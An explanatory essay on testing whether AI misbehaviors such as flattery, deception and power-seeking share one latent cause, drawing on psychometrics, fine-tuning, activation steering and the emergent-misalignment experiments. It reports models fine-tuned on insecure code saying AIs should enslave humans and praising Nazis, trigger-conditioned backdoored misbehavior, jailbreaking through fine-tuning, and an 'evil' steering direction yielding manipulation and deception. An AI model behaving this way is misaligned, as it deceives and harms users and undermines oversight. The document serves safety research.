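# Testing for a common cause of AI behavior by fine-tuning or steering one behavior

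## Latent causes, fine-tuning and steering

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. These models sometimes misbehave, and one model might flatter its users, deceive them about its work, and seek power by taking more access to computer systems than its task requires. These behaviors may all come from one general disposition that appears differently in different settings, or they may be three separate habits, each learned from a different part of the model's training.

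If one disposition causes flattery, deception and power-seeking, a developer who finds flattery has reason to look for deception too, and weakening the disposition should reduce all three. If they are three separate habits, training away flattery won't reduce deception, and a model that does well on a flattery test may still seek power. To try to find out which is the case, researchers train or steer a model on one behavior and then measure the others. A change in a behavior that nobody trained or steered is called *spillover*. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

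### Why correlations do not settle the question

Psychologists have faced the same problem for more than a century. They can't observe intelligence or depression directly, only test scores and symptoms that tend to go together. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because of a single general intelligence. In his account, general intelligence is a *latent cause*, an unobserved variable that produces several observed ones, called its *indicators*, and so explains why they go together. In the case above, the disposition would be the latent cause, and flattery, deception and power-seeking would be its indicators.

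VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, gives the standard form of the model:

X_i = λ_i η + ε_i

X_i is the i-th indicator, η (eta) is the latent cause, and ε_i (epsilon) is random error, which covers everything else that affects the indicator. The *loading* λ_i (lambda) measures how strongly the indicator responds to a change in the latent cause. If we measure every variable in standard deviations, a loading of 0.8 means that raising the latent cause by one standard deviation raises the indicator by 0.8.

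When the errors are independent, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. If flattery has a loading of 0.8, deception 0.7 and power-seeking 0.6, then across a large collection of models, flattery and deception will correlate at 0.56, flattery and power-seeking at 0.48, and deception and power-seeking at 0.42.

In a structure with no latent cause, flattery could directly raise deception, perhaps because a model that has praised bad work goes on to defend the praise, and both could directly raise power-seeking. If a one-unit rise in flattery raises deception by 0.56, and power-seeking responds to flattery with a strength of 0.36 and to deception with a strength of 0.22, the three correlations are again 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. These correlations will fit both structures equally well, however many models we collect.

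This difficulty does not depend on the numbers chosen here. In *Network Psychometrics*, Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016) showed that for yes-or-no variables, a certain class of latent-variable models yields exactly the same probabilities as a class of network models, in which the variables act on each other and have no common cause. Their running example is depression. Poor sleep, low energy and low self-esteem may all come from one underlying condition, or poor sleep may reduce energy, which lowers self-esteem. A common cause leaves every pair of its indicators associated even after we hold the other indicators fixed, so observing that some pairs become independent counts against one. But the good fit of a common-cause model does not establish that a common cause exists. VanderWeele makes the same point about factor analysis, which estimates loadings from correlations. A one-factor model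 can fit the data well even if the factor causes nothing.

Interventions can distinguish causal structures that observation cannot. Epskamp and colleagues consider the symptoms "insomnia" and "feelings of worthlessness". If the symptoms form a network, a treatment that acts on insomnia alone should also change feelings of worthlessness. If a latent depression causes both, feelings of worthlessness should not change, because the treatment has not affected the depression. In the numerical example, if a researcher raises flattery by one unit and intervenes on nothing else, deception rises by 0.56 in the network and does not change in the common-cause model. Observation could not reveal this difference because flattery was high only when its usual causes made it high, whereas the researcher now sets its level from outside.

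Changing flattery alone is much harder in a language model than in theory. A training run meant to raise flattery may raise the latent disposition instead, and deception would then rise under the common-cause model too. Each causal structure's predictions therefore depend on what the intervention actually changes.

A more direct approach is also possible, which is to identify the latent variable independently. Epskamp and colleagues note that this could refute the network account of depression, for instance if the variable turned out to be a serotonin shortage in the brain, though they did not expect psychology to manage it soon. Researchers who study language models are better placed to do this because they can read and change any number inside an open model, then run the same prompt again.

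### Changing a model by training

A model's behavior depends on its *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. A pretrained model is not yet an assistant. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Further training teaches it to answer that the capital is Paris.

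One way to do this is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect prompts together with the answers they want, and adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. Usually only the answer's tokens count toward the training loss, so the model learns to write the answers rather than the prompts. In *narrow fine-tuning*, all the examples come from one task or show one behavior. The training set might be a few thousand flattering replies or pieces of bad medical advice.

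Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Most of the experiments on open models use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or *LoRA*, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Where the original table W₀ has d rows and k columns, LoRA trains a tall thin table B with d rows and r columns and a short wide table A with r rows and k columns. The adapted model then uses

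W = W₀ + BA

The number r is the *rank*. In GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, one such table can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries. A correction of rank 4 needs only 98,304. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Subtracting BA afterwards recovers it, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after training.

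A small adapter can also miss parts of a model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets, using LoRA at rank 32. The average rate of bad behavior in one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. They suggest that the model's unusual architecture may be responsible, since the adapter reached the attention weights (which let the model combine information from different tokens) in only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, the lack of spillover is a result of the fine-tuning method and is not evidence about how the model's behaviors are connected.

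In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples. Each answer receives a score, the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards particular words, while reinforcement learning from human feedback compares whole answers and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen any behavior that scores well, including behavior nobody intended. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA performs about as well as full training in reinforcement learning, even at minimal rank.

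The least invasive way to change a model's behavior is with a *system prompt*, which leaves the weights unchanged. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. In Lambert's example, it tells the model that it is a friendly chatbot who always answers in the style of a pirate. The model stops answering this way when the instruction is removed. For the study of common causes, system prompts are mainly useful because researchers can give the same model two contrasting roles and compare what happens inside it.

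### Changing a model's activations

A language model computes in layers. For each token, every layer passes on a list of numbers that represents the text so far. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and the running list that passes from layer to layer is the *residual stream*. The list has 5,120 entries in the 48-layer model from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The activations differ with every token, while the model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

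We can treat such a list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A *direction* is a vector in this space along which some trait or concept varies. The usual way to find one is to average the activations recorded while the model shows the trait, then subtract the average of those recorded while it does not.

Suppose a toy model has only three numbers in its residual stream. Its average activation is (3, 5, 1) when it flatters and (0, 1, 1) when it does not. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a flattery direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). On a new prompt, the model's activation is h = (1, 2, 5). To find how much of h lies along v, we multiply matching entries and add the products: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 2.2.

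*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. *Ablation* removes the direction by subtracting h's component along v, which here gives h′ = h − 2.2v.

| Operation | Resulting activation | Amount along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2, 5) | 2.2 |
| Steering, α = 3 | (2.8, 4.4, 5) | 5.2 |
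| Steering, α = −3 | (−0.8, −0.4, 5) | −0.8 |
| Ablation | (−0.32, 0.24, 5) | 0 |

The third entry never moves, because v has no component there. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount. Ablation sets every activation's component along v to zero, so later layers cannot use this direction to distinguish a prompt that called for a lot of flattery from one that called for none. Researchers can also ablate several directions together, which removes a *subspace*. Steering and ablation both leave the weights unchanged, and their effects stop when the intervention does.

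The effect of steering depends a good deal on its strength. Lambert describes a model steered along a direction for "evil". At a coefficient of 0.5 its advice was slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it suggested manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produced extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. For that reason Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, first looked for the range of strengths at which the output stayed coherent for each direction, and measured behavior only within that range.

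A direction may also include traits other than the one it is named for. If the flattering examples were also longer and warmer than the others, then v is partly a direction for length and warmth, and adding it changes those directly. Nadaf guarded against this by having the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from how the prompt described the speaker.

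### Scoring behavior

All of these experiments produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers use a *judge model* to measure how badly a model behaves. This is a second language model that reads each question and answer and returns a score. Most work on emergent misalignment follows the protocol of the original study, by Jan Betley and colleagues, in which the judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100. The *alignment* score runs from 0 for a harmful or unethical answer to 100 for a safe and helpful one. The *coherence* score runs from 0 for nonsense to 100 for an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

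The *misalignment rate* is the share of coherent answers that fall below the alignment threshold. If a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are incoherent and 8 of the other 80 score below an alignment threshold of 30, the rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, which heavy training or steering can produce and which a judge might well mark as badly aligned. It does not exclude answers for being wrong or nasty. Under the judge's coherence instructions in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a completely incorrect answer can still score 100, for instance "something a mean person might say".

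These misalignment rates depend on the judge and the scoring rules. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Part of the spread came from whether an answer that scored exactly on the threshold counted. This choice matters when a judge uses few distinct scores. Nadaf found that the judge in that study used only about ten, so a cutoff at 30 largely counted how often it gave one particular score. Judges also spread their scores differently. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini put 81% of its scores at the ends of the scale, against 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and their rankings of the answers agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

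Comparisons are more reliable when the same judge scores all the answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) varied the alignment threshold from 20 to 40 in steps of five across 509,453 scored answers. In more than 96% of training runs, the misalignment rate still changed in the same direction. A rise from 2% to 20% under one judge is therefore good evidence that something changed, but the difference between 10% in one study and 15% in another may only reflect different scoring methods.

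A single rate also lumps the indicators together, which makes it less useful for studying common causes. Domingues and colleagues score eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy (flattery) and discrimination, and give the judge separate instructions for each. Even separate scores can rise together simply because a model has lost knowledge in fine-tuning. Such a model gives more false answers, and a judge that compares those answers with a reference may count them as hallucination or deception. To catch this, Domingues and colleagues also test each model on science questions, arithmetic and instruction-following, and flag any case in which misalignment rises while ability falls by more than five percentage points. For nearly every harmful dataset, they also train a control model on the same prompts with good answers, to separate the effect of the bad answers from the effect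 of fine-tuning itself.

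## What a single shared cause predicts when one part is changed

If we score each behavior separately and compare it with a control, we get one shift per behavior. Training a model on flattery might raise flattery a lot, deception a little and power-seeking not at all. To judge whether these shifts support a common cause, we need to know which patterns of shifts a common cause could produce.

The common-cause model gives every behavior the same form:

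X_i = λ_i η + ε_i

If this equation only describes correlations, it does not predict what would happen if somebody intervened. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) call this descriptive version the *basic* model in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*. Their *structural* model adds the causal claims that outside influences reach the indicators only through η and that the indicators have no effects of their own. Someone who thinks that one disposition produces flattery, deception and power-seeking has something like the structural model in mind.

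Under a common cause, raising flattery alone leaves deception unchanged. A *surgical* change sets flattery, the first indicator, to some value x and directly changes nothing else. X_1 = x replaces flattery's old equation, but deception still follows X_2 = λ_2 η + ε_2, and the common cause η does not depend on flattery. Power-seeking stays unchanged for the same reason.

Suppose the researcher raises the disposition itself by Δ (delta). Each indicator goes from λ_i η + ε_i to λ_i (η + Δ) + ε_i, so it shifts by λ_i Δ. An indicator with a loading of 0.8 moves four times as far as one with a loading of 0.2, and dividing any indicator's shift by its loading gives Δ.

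A common cause is therefore compatible with no spillover or with spillover into every behavior, but not with spillover in arbitrary proportions, so an experiment can count against it.

### The proportionality test

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt turned this into a statistical test. Take any variable Z that has no connection to the indicators except through η. It could be a treatment, such as whether a model received a certain kind of training. Among the cases that share one value of Z, the average of X_i equals λ_i times the average of η, plus a constant. Subtract the same expression for another value of Z and the constant disappears, leaving λ_i times the difference in average η. That difference is the same for every indicator. So for any two indicators i and j,

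(shift in X_i) / λ_i = (shift in X_j) / λ_j

If a treatment changes one indicator and leaves another alone, the structural model is false, however well a single factor fits the correlations.

Since Z can be any variable, it can also be an outcome, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to life satisfaction and death. The Satisfaction with Life Scale consists of five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. A single factor fits the answers well, so researchers usually add the five ratings together. In an earlier study of 12,998 people, those in the top third of the scale were 0.74 times as likely to die over four years as those in the bottom third. Taken one at a time, four of the statements gave ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", gave 0.98, which is almost no association.

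If all five statements reflected one quantity, and deaths were related to the answers only through that quantity, the fifth statement's association with deaths should have been consistent with its loading. On 12,135 complete records, the test statistic was 57.25. If the structural model were true, the statistic would average about 4 and would be this high about once in a hundred billion samples.

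Nobody randomized life satisfaction, and healthier people may be more satisfied, but that does not explain why the structural model failed. If poor health lowers satisfaction and also raises the risk of death, then under the model it still affects the five answers through η, and the resulting associations should still be proportional to the loadings. The rejection rules out a single causal variable behind the scale but does not show what is there instead. There might be two variables, or five, or the statements might matter individually. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider the scale a useful summary of how people feel about their lives.

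A sum or average can hide this kind of failure. VanderWeele describes a study of 76,362 nurses in which those in the top quarter of a social integration index had a 21% lower rate of heart disease than those in the bottom quarter. The index combined attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. When each was examined separately, frequent attendance at religious services was associated with the rate of heart disease, and the other three showed almost no association. Similarly, one behavior could account for nearly all of a rise in an overall misalignment rate.

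Changes may also depart only slightly from the predicted proportions. *To g or Not to g?* examined the Flynn effect, the rise in intelligence test scores over generations, in children aged 7 to 15. A model in which all the gains ran through general intelligence (g) fit the data reasonably well. But on eight of the 11 subtests, the gain differed from what the subtest's loading predicted by a modest but statistically significant amount. With enough data, almost any exact proportionality will fail a significance test, so the size of the departures matters too. These results seem to fit a general gain with some smaller specific gains better than no general gain at all.

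This version of the test requires the loadings. With at least three indicators, we can estimate them from correlations: λ_1² = r_12 r_13 / r_23, where r_ij is the correlation between indicators i and j. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. The estimate also requires a good number of comparable models, which are hard to get because each one costs millions of dollars to train and many may have learned from the same data.

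VanderWeele and Vansteelandt offer a second version of the test that works without the loadings but needs at least three conditions, such as an untouched model and two differently trained copies. They prove that the proportionality above holds exactly when every shift is a product α_i β_z, where α_i depends only on the indicator and β_z only on the condition. So if one kind of training raises deception twice as much as power-seeking, any other training that acts through η must also move deception twice as much as power-seeking. On the life satisfaction data, with people grouped by both survival and exercise, this version also rejected the structural model (a statistic of 141.73, against an expected value of 8).

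### Three lists of shifts

Suppose flattery has a loading of 0.8, deception 0.4 and power-seeking 0.2. A developer trains the model on flattering replies and measures how much each of the three behaviors shifts, in the same units as the loadings.

| Shifts in flattery, deception, power-seeking | Each shift divided by its loading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 1, 1 | Fits: η rose by 1 |
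| 1.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.5, 1, 1 | Fits if training also raised flattery directly by 0.4 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.4 | 1, 0.25, 2 | Does not fit |

The shifts 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2 violate the strict structural model, in which flattery can change only through η. That restriction is too strict for training, because a developer can always teach an AI a few more flattering phrases, and doing so is little evidence about whether a disposition connects flattery to deception. It makes more sense to let training affect the trained behavior directly as well as through η, and to require only that the *other* behaviors change through η.

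The direct effect can take any value, so the trained behavior no longer provides evidence about the common cause, and the test depends entirely on the untrained behaviors. It needs at least two of them, because some value of Δ will always fit a single one.

The shifts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4 still don't fit the model. The shift in deception implies that η rose by 0.25, while the shift in power-seeking implies that it rose by 2, and no direct effect on flattery can reconcile these. Adding a second direct effect, for example on power-seeking, would make the model fit. But if we allow every behavior its own direct effect, the model can fit any set of shifts, with or without the common cause.

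### Changing every behavior in turn

Even if the spillover has the proportions that a single shared cause predicts, it can have another explanation. The two structures compared earlier produce the same correlations, and they can also produce the same spillover.

If flattery is raised by one unit in the version with direct links, deception rises by 0.56. Power-seeking rises by 0.36 directly and by 0.56 × 0.22, or 0.12, through deception, for a total of 0.48. (Woodward's *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry* makes this distinction between a cause's total effect and its contribution along each path.) If instead the common cause exists, with loadings of 0.8 for flattery, 0.7 for deception and 0.6 for power-seeking, and training on flattery raises it by 0.8, the increases are the same: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for deception and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for power-seeking.

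If the developer trains on deception instead, the two structures lead to different results. With a common cause, flattery should also rise if the training changed η. With the direct links above, flattery cannot rise, because no link runs from deception back to flattery. So it helps to intervene on each behavior in turn and compare every result with an untouched control. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) describes the same design for psychology, with attitudes in place of behaviors.

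The results form a cross-effect matrix. Its entry S_ij is the change in behavior j after an intervention on behavior i, so each row belongs to one intervention. If intervention i moves the common cause by a_i, then for every behavior other than the trained one,

S_ij = a_i λ_j

On the diagonal (i = j), S_ii = a_i λ_i + d_i, where d_i is the direct effect on the trained behavior. In an example that adds a fourth behavior, sabotage, the loadings are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and the four interventions raise η by 1, 0.5, 2 and 1.5.

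| Trained on | Flattery | Deception | Power-seeking | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | – | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Deception | 0.4 | – | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Power-seeking | 1.6 | 0.8 | – | 1.2 |
| Sabotage | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | – |

Choose two interventions, i and j, and two other behaviors, k and l. Then S_ik S_jl = (a_i λ_k)(a_j λ_l), and S_il S_jk = (a_i λ_l)(a_j λ_k). These are the same four numbers multiplied in a different order, so

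S_ik S_jl = S_il S_jk

For the flattery and deception rows and the last two columns, 0.2 × 0.3 and 0.6 × 0.1 both equal 0.06. This *matching-products* test doesn't require knowing the loadings or the a_i, and it doesn't use the diagonal. With three behaviors, there is only one condition of this kind, S_12 S_23 S_31 = S_13 S_32 S_21, which holds because each side is the product of all the a's and all the λ's. With two behaviors, there is no such condition.

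Products also match trivially when both are zero, so zeros need a separate check. If S_ij is zero under a common cause, either a_i is zero and the intervention does not spread to any other behavior, or λ_j is zero and no intervention spreads to behavior j. In the example with direct links, training on deception raises power-seeking but not flattery. A common cause could produce this only if flattery had a loading of zero, but flattery correlates strongly with both other behaviors.

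The numbers S_ij and S_ji do not have to be equal. In the table, training on power-seeking raises flattery by 1.6, while training on flattery raises power-seeking by only 0.2. Their signs are more constrained. Multiplying them gives

S_ij S_ji = (a_i λ_j)(a_j λ_i) = (a_i λ_i)(a_j λ_j)

The term a_i λ_i is intervention i's effect on its own target through η. If both interventions raise their own targets through η, the product of their terms is positive, so S_ij and S_ji must have the same sign. In that case, for example, training on deception cannot raise flattery while training on flattery lowers deception.

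That assumption may fail even if training on flattery raises flattery, because the direct effect d_i may have done that alone. Suppose the training replies are so affectionate that they lower the disposition by 0.5. With a loading of 0.8, flattery loses 0.4 through the disposition but gains 1.0 from the direct effect, so it rises by 0.6. Deception, with a loading of 0.4, falls by 0.2. If training on deception raises the disposition and so raises flattery, the effect of each behavior's training on the other has the opposite sign, even though the two behaviors share one cause.

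If a single cause has only positive loadings, the effects in each row of the matrix, apart from the diagonal, must all have the same sign. If the affectionate training lowered deception, it would also lower power-seeking and sabotage. If it lowered deception but raised sabotage, no single cause with positive loadings could account for the row. Real matrices contain both kinds of pattern. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs in which both effects were significant, whereas all five steering vectors in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) mainly made the model act more and defer less.

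A failed test rules out a single common cause, but not several. With several latent causes, each behavior's shift is a sum with one term per cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt note that this model still constrains the data as long as there are more indicators than causes, so a researcher who suspects three dispositions needs to measure at least four behaviors, and preferably many more.

### Training is not a surgical change

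The argument so far assumes that we know what the intervention changed. In Woodward's account, manipulating C shows that C causes E only if any resulting change in E comes about through C. Fine-tuning rarely meets this standard. Training on flattering replies may change η, something specific to flattery, or many things at once.

Practice on ability tests can produce a behavior-specific change. People who repeatedly take the same kind of test get better at it, but *Practice-Oriented Retest Learning as the Basic Form of Cognitive Plasticity*, a review of research on older adults, concludes that practice on reasoning tasks mostly helps with similar tasks that use the same processes. The likely reasons people improve include memorized items, strategies they discover for themselves and familiarity with the testing situation, none of which would raise general intelligence. Most psychologists would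 conclude that practice on one test is a poor way to change general intelligence, not that general intelligence doesn't exist. Similarly, if a model learns to flatter and nothing else changes, there may still be a shared disposition that the training didn't change.

Broader training can give broader gains. *We Can Boost IQ* revisits an experiment by the psychologist Kvashchev that measured people on 28 tests. The training affected fluid ability (reasoning on unfamiliar problems) and crystallized ability (acquired knowledge) about equally. A rise in general intelligence would produce roughly this pattern, but so could a broad program that taught many separate skills.

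An intervention is *fat-handed* if it acts directly on several variables at once, and *soft* if it pushes a variable in some direction without taking full control of its value. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both, and that researchers lack the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from them. Fat-handedness is a more serious problem for the tests above than softness. Fine-tuning is soft, but this does little harm because the tests compare shifts and do not require fixing a behavior at a set level.

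Suppose the training set contains replies that praise a terrible poem as a masterpiece. These replies are both flattering and false, so a model trained on them may learn to write false statements. Its deception score will then rise even if no disposition connects flattery and deception and neither affects the other. If the judge's instructions also count insincere praise as deception, the same reply raises both scores, and part of the apparent spillover is one behavior counted twice.

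One behavior label can also cover several different behaviors. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) gives the example of impaired concentration, a symptom that may mean a mental blank, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. These have different causes and effects, so a model that uses one variable for all three gets the causes wrong. "Deception" could easily cover false praise, invented citations and hidden sabotage, and training might affect only one of them.

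Language model researchers can do more about this than psychologists can, because they choose every training example. They can write one set of flattering replies that contains false statements and another that doesn't, then train a separate copy of the same model on each. If deception rises only with the set that contains false statements, the content of the data explains the spread better than a common cause does. If it rises equally with both, the fat-handed explanation becomes much less plausible, although some other feature the two sets share could still be responsible.

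### What interventions can still identify

An intervention can be useful even if it is imperfect. Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, use an example in which fear and loathing are two yes-or-no indicators of a hidden depression. The model has five unknowns: how common depression is, and how likely fear and loathing each are with it and without it. The data provide only three independent numbers, because the shares of the four combinations must add up to one. Infinitely many sets of values for the unknowns therefore fit the data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

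If everyone is then given a treatment that makes depression less common, the data supply three more numbers, and the only new unknown is how common depression is after the treatment. That gives six numbers for six unknowns, and there is one solution apart from some extreme cases. Romeijn and Williamson need to know only that the treatment reduced depression, not by how much. They also allow the treatment to change other things, as long as none of those things causes fear or loathing.

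This argument is fairly useful for language models because it doesn't require knowing how far a given training run moves a hidden disposition, which nobody knows. But it assumes the common cause, so it can measure how strongly each behavior responds to the disposition, not whether the disposition exists. With a third behavior, there are eight unknowns and 14 independent numbers, so the data can contradict the model. Romeijn and Williamson suggest looking for a richer model when that happens.

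The argument also assumes that the treatment doesn't change how the latent cause affects the indicators. Romeijn and Williamson call an intervention that changes other causal relationships *non-modular*. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) compares the resulting error to measuring one group in miles and the other in kilometers. Fine-tuning could easily be non-modular, because any disposition acts on behavior through the model's weights, which fine-tuning changes. A trained copy may therefore have a different loading for deception as well as a different level of the disposition. A mismatch in the products would then show that the simple model had failed, but not that no disposition existed. Comparing several strengths of the same training run would help reveal a change in loadings, because such a change makes the proportions drift as training continues.

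Suppose a developer trains a model on flattery and then measures deception and power-seeking. The table lists the possible interpretations of the results. Being fat-handed is a property of the intervention, so it can occur with any of the three causal structures.

| | Deception and power-seeking change too | Only flattery changes |
|---|---|---|
| One common cause | Training moved η. The shifts in deception and power-seeking should be proportional to their loadings. | Training changed only the part specific to flattery. The common cause may still exist. |
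| Separate causes | Training must have reached several of the causes at once. | This is the expected result. |
| Direct links between behaviors | Flattery affects the others. The effect may run one way, so training on deception may leave flattery unchanged. | No link runs from flattery to the others, or the links are too weak to detect. |
| Fat-handed change | Training acted on each behavior directly, and the sizes depend on what the training examples contained. | Training did not act directly on the other two, or its direct effects cancelled out effects by another route. |

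No result in this table proves or refutes a common cause, but the results are still evidence. Spillover is more likely if the behaviors share a cause, so it supports a common cause, and more strongly the more carefully the developer has ruled out a fat-handed change. This matters most for emergent misalignment, where the harmful answers concern topics far from the training data. A lack of spillover counts against a common cause to the extent that the training should have changed that cause. One failure to spread is weak evidence. If training on each behavior in turn never changed the others, every run might still have missed the shared disposition, but there would be little reason left to believe in it.

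### Ceilings and curved scores

The proportionality and matching-products tests also assume that scores rise in a straight line with the latent cause, which bounded scores cannot do indefinitely. Suppose three behaviors respond equally strongly to the latent cause, but the untrained model shows them at rates of 5%, 50% and 90%. A shift that multiplies the odds of each behavior by about 2.7 raises the rates to 12.5%, 73% and 96%, or by 7.5, 23 and 6 percentage points. Someone who compared these rises directly would wrongly conclude that the behaviors had very different loadings or no common cause.

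The cutoff in the misalignment rate can also hide an effect. Suppose training lowers every answer's alignment score by 20 points, so that scores fall from 95 to 75 on one set of questions and from 45 to 25 on another. If answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, the misalignment rate stays at zero for the first set and jumps to 100% for the second. A zero in a cross-effect matrix may therefore mean either that the disposition did not affect a behavior or that it lowered the scores without pushing any below the cutoff.

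Ability tests show a milder form of curvature. In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, a study of children from kindergarten onward, general ability tended to add less to test scores at higher levels of ability. Of 34 estimates of this curvature, 26 were negative, six did not differ from zero and two were positive. Most of the effects were small, so they would distort the proportions only slightly.

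Researchers can avoid some of the distortion by comparing changes in odds instead of rates, or by using the judge's average score instead of the share below a cutoff. They can also apply the same intervention at several strengths and check whether the scores follow a straight line. Ong and colleagues did this with five steering strengths and a judge score between 1 and 4, and found only minor departures from a line. Almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a small enough range, so weak interventions suit the matching-products test better than strong ones, although weak effects are harder to tell from noise.

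The sign test is much less sensitive to these problems. If every score rises with the latent cause, however unevenly, an intervention that raises the cause cannot lower the score for any untrained behavior, though a ceiling can shrink the increase to zero.

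## Training one bad behavior and watching the others

### The insecure-code experiment

This line of research started with an experiment by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers contained only code, with no comment or warning. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the function in the answer also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. The researchers posted their first results in February 2025, and *Nature* published the extended paper in January 2026.

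As expected, the trained GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests, while the original model rarely did. Betley and colleagues also asked both models eight questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave no misaligned answers, while the trained model gave them about 20% of the time. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful or illegal advice, though its training examples contained nothing like this.

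The 20% figure depends a lot on the questions. Betley and colleagues selected those eight, and they registered a wider set of 48 before testing the models on it. Rates on the wider set were much lower. One reviewer noted in the journal's *Peer Review File* that every model except GPT-4o scored around 3% or less. The researchers replied with results for a newer model, GPT-4.1, which gave far more misaligned answers than GPT-4o on the same 48 questions. They also argued that the exact rate matters less than whether the effect exists. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the effects of training spread at all. It is less helpful for testing a common cause, because those tests compare the sizes of shifts, and a rate that changes this much with the choice of questions is a poor measure of size.

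The effect was also stronger in more capable models. It was nearly absent in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. Finding no effect in a small model is therefore weak evidence about larger ones.

### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained a second group of models on the same requests, but with secure code as the answers. These models did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code alone cannot explain the spread of misalignment.

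A more informative control used the same insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked openly for flawed code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on this version gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. If the code alone had caused the other misaligned behavior, it should have done so here too. Betley and colleagues concluded that the spread depends on the intention the assistant appears to have, not only on what it writes.

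The reviewer objected that the mention of a class might be a strong harmless cue that overrides whatever the model has learned from the code. Jan Dubiński and colleagues later found some support for this in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same classroom data and again saw almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When they rewrote the questions so that the user was preparing materials for a class and needed the answer for legitimate purposes, the rate rose to 7.1%. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both versions, and GPT-4o trained on the classroom data reached only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, at least, the classroom request had not fully prevented the misalignment, but had tied some of it to a cue that the standard questions lacked.

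As another control, Betley and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment is just a loss of the habit of refusing. They jailbroke models by training them to comply with harmful requests. These models did comply, but they didn't give malicious answers to harmless questions the way the insecure-code models did. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests.

If a common cause exists, training on insecure code must have raised it, since several kinds of malicious answer became more common together. Compliance with harmful requests hardly changed, so its loading on that cause must be close to zero. "Bad behavior" is therefore too broad a name for whatever the training changed.

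Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. The training can't simply have damaged the models, because the weights were the same with and without the trigger and damage would show up in both cases. If a latent variable η produces the misbehavior, its value must vary between conversations with the same model, so a fair comparison of two behaviors must measure both under the same conditions.

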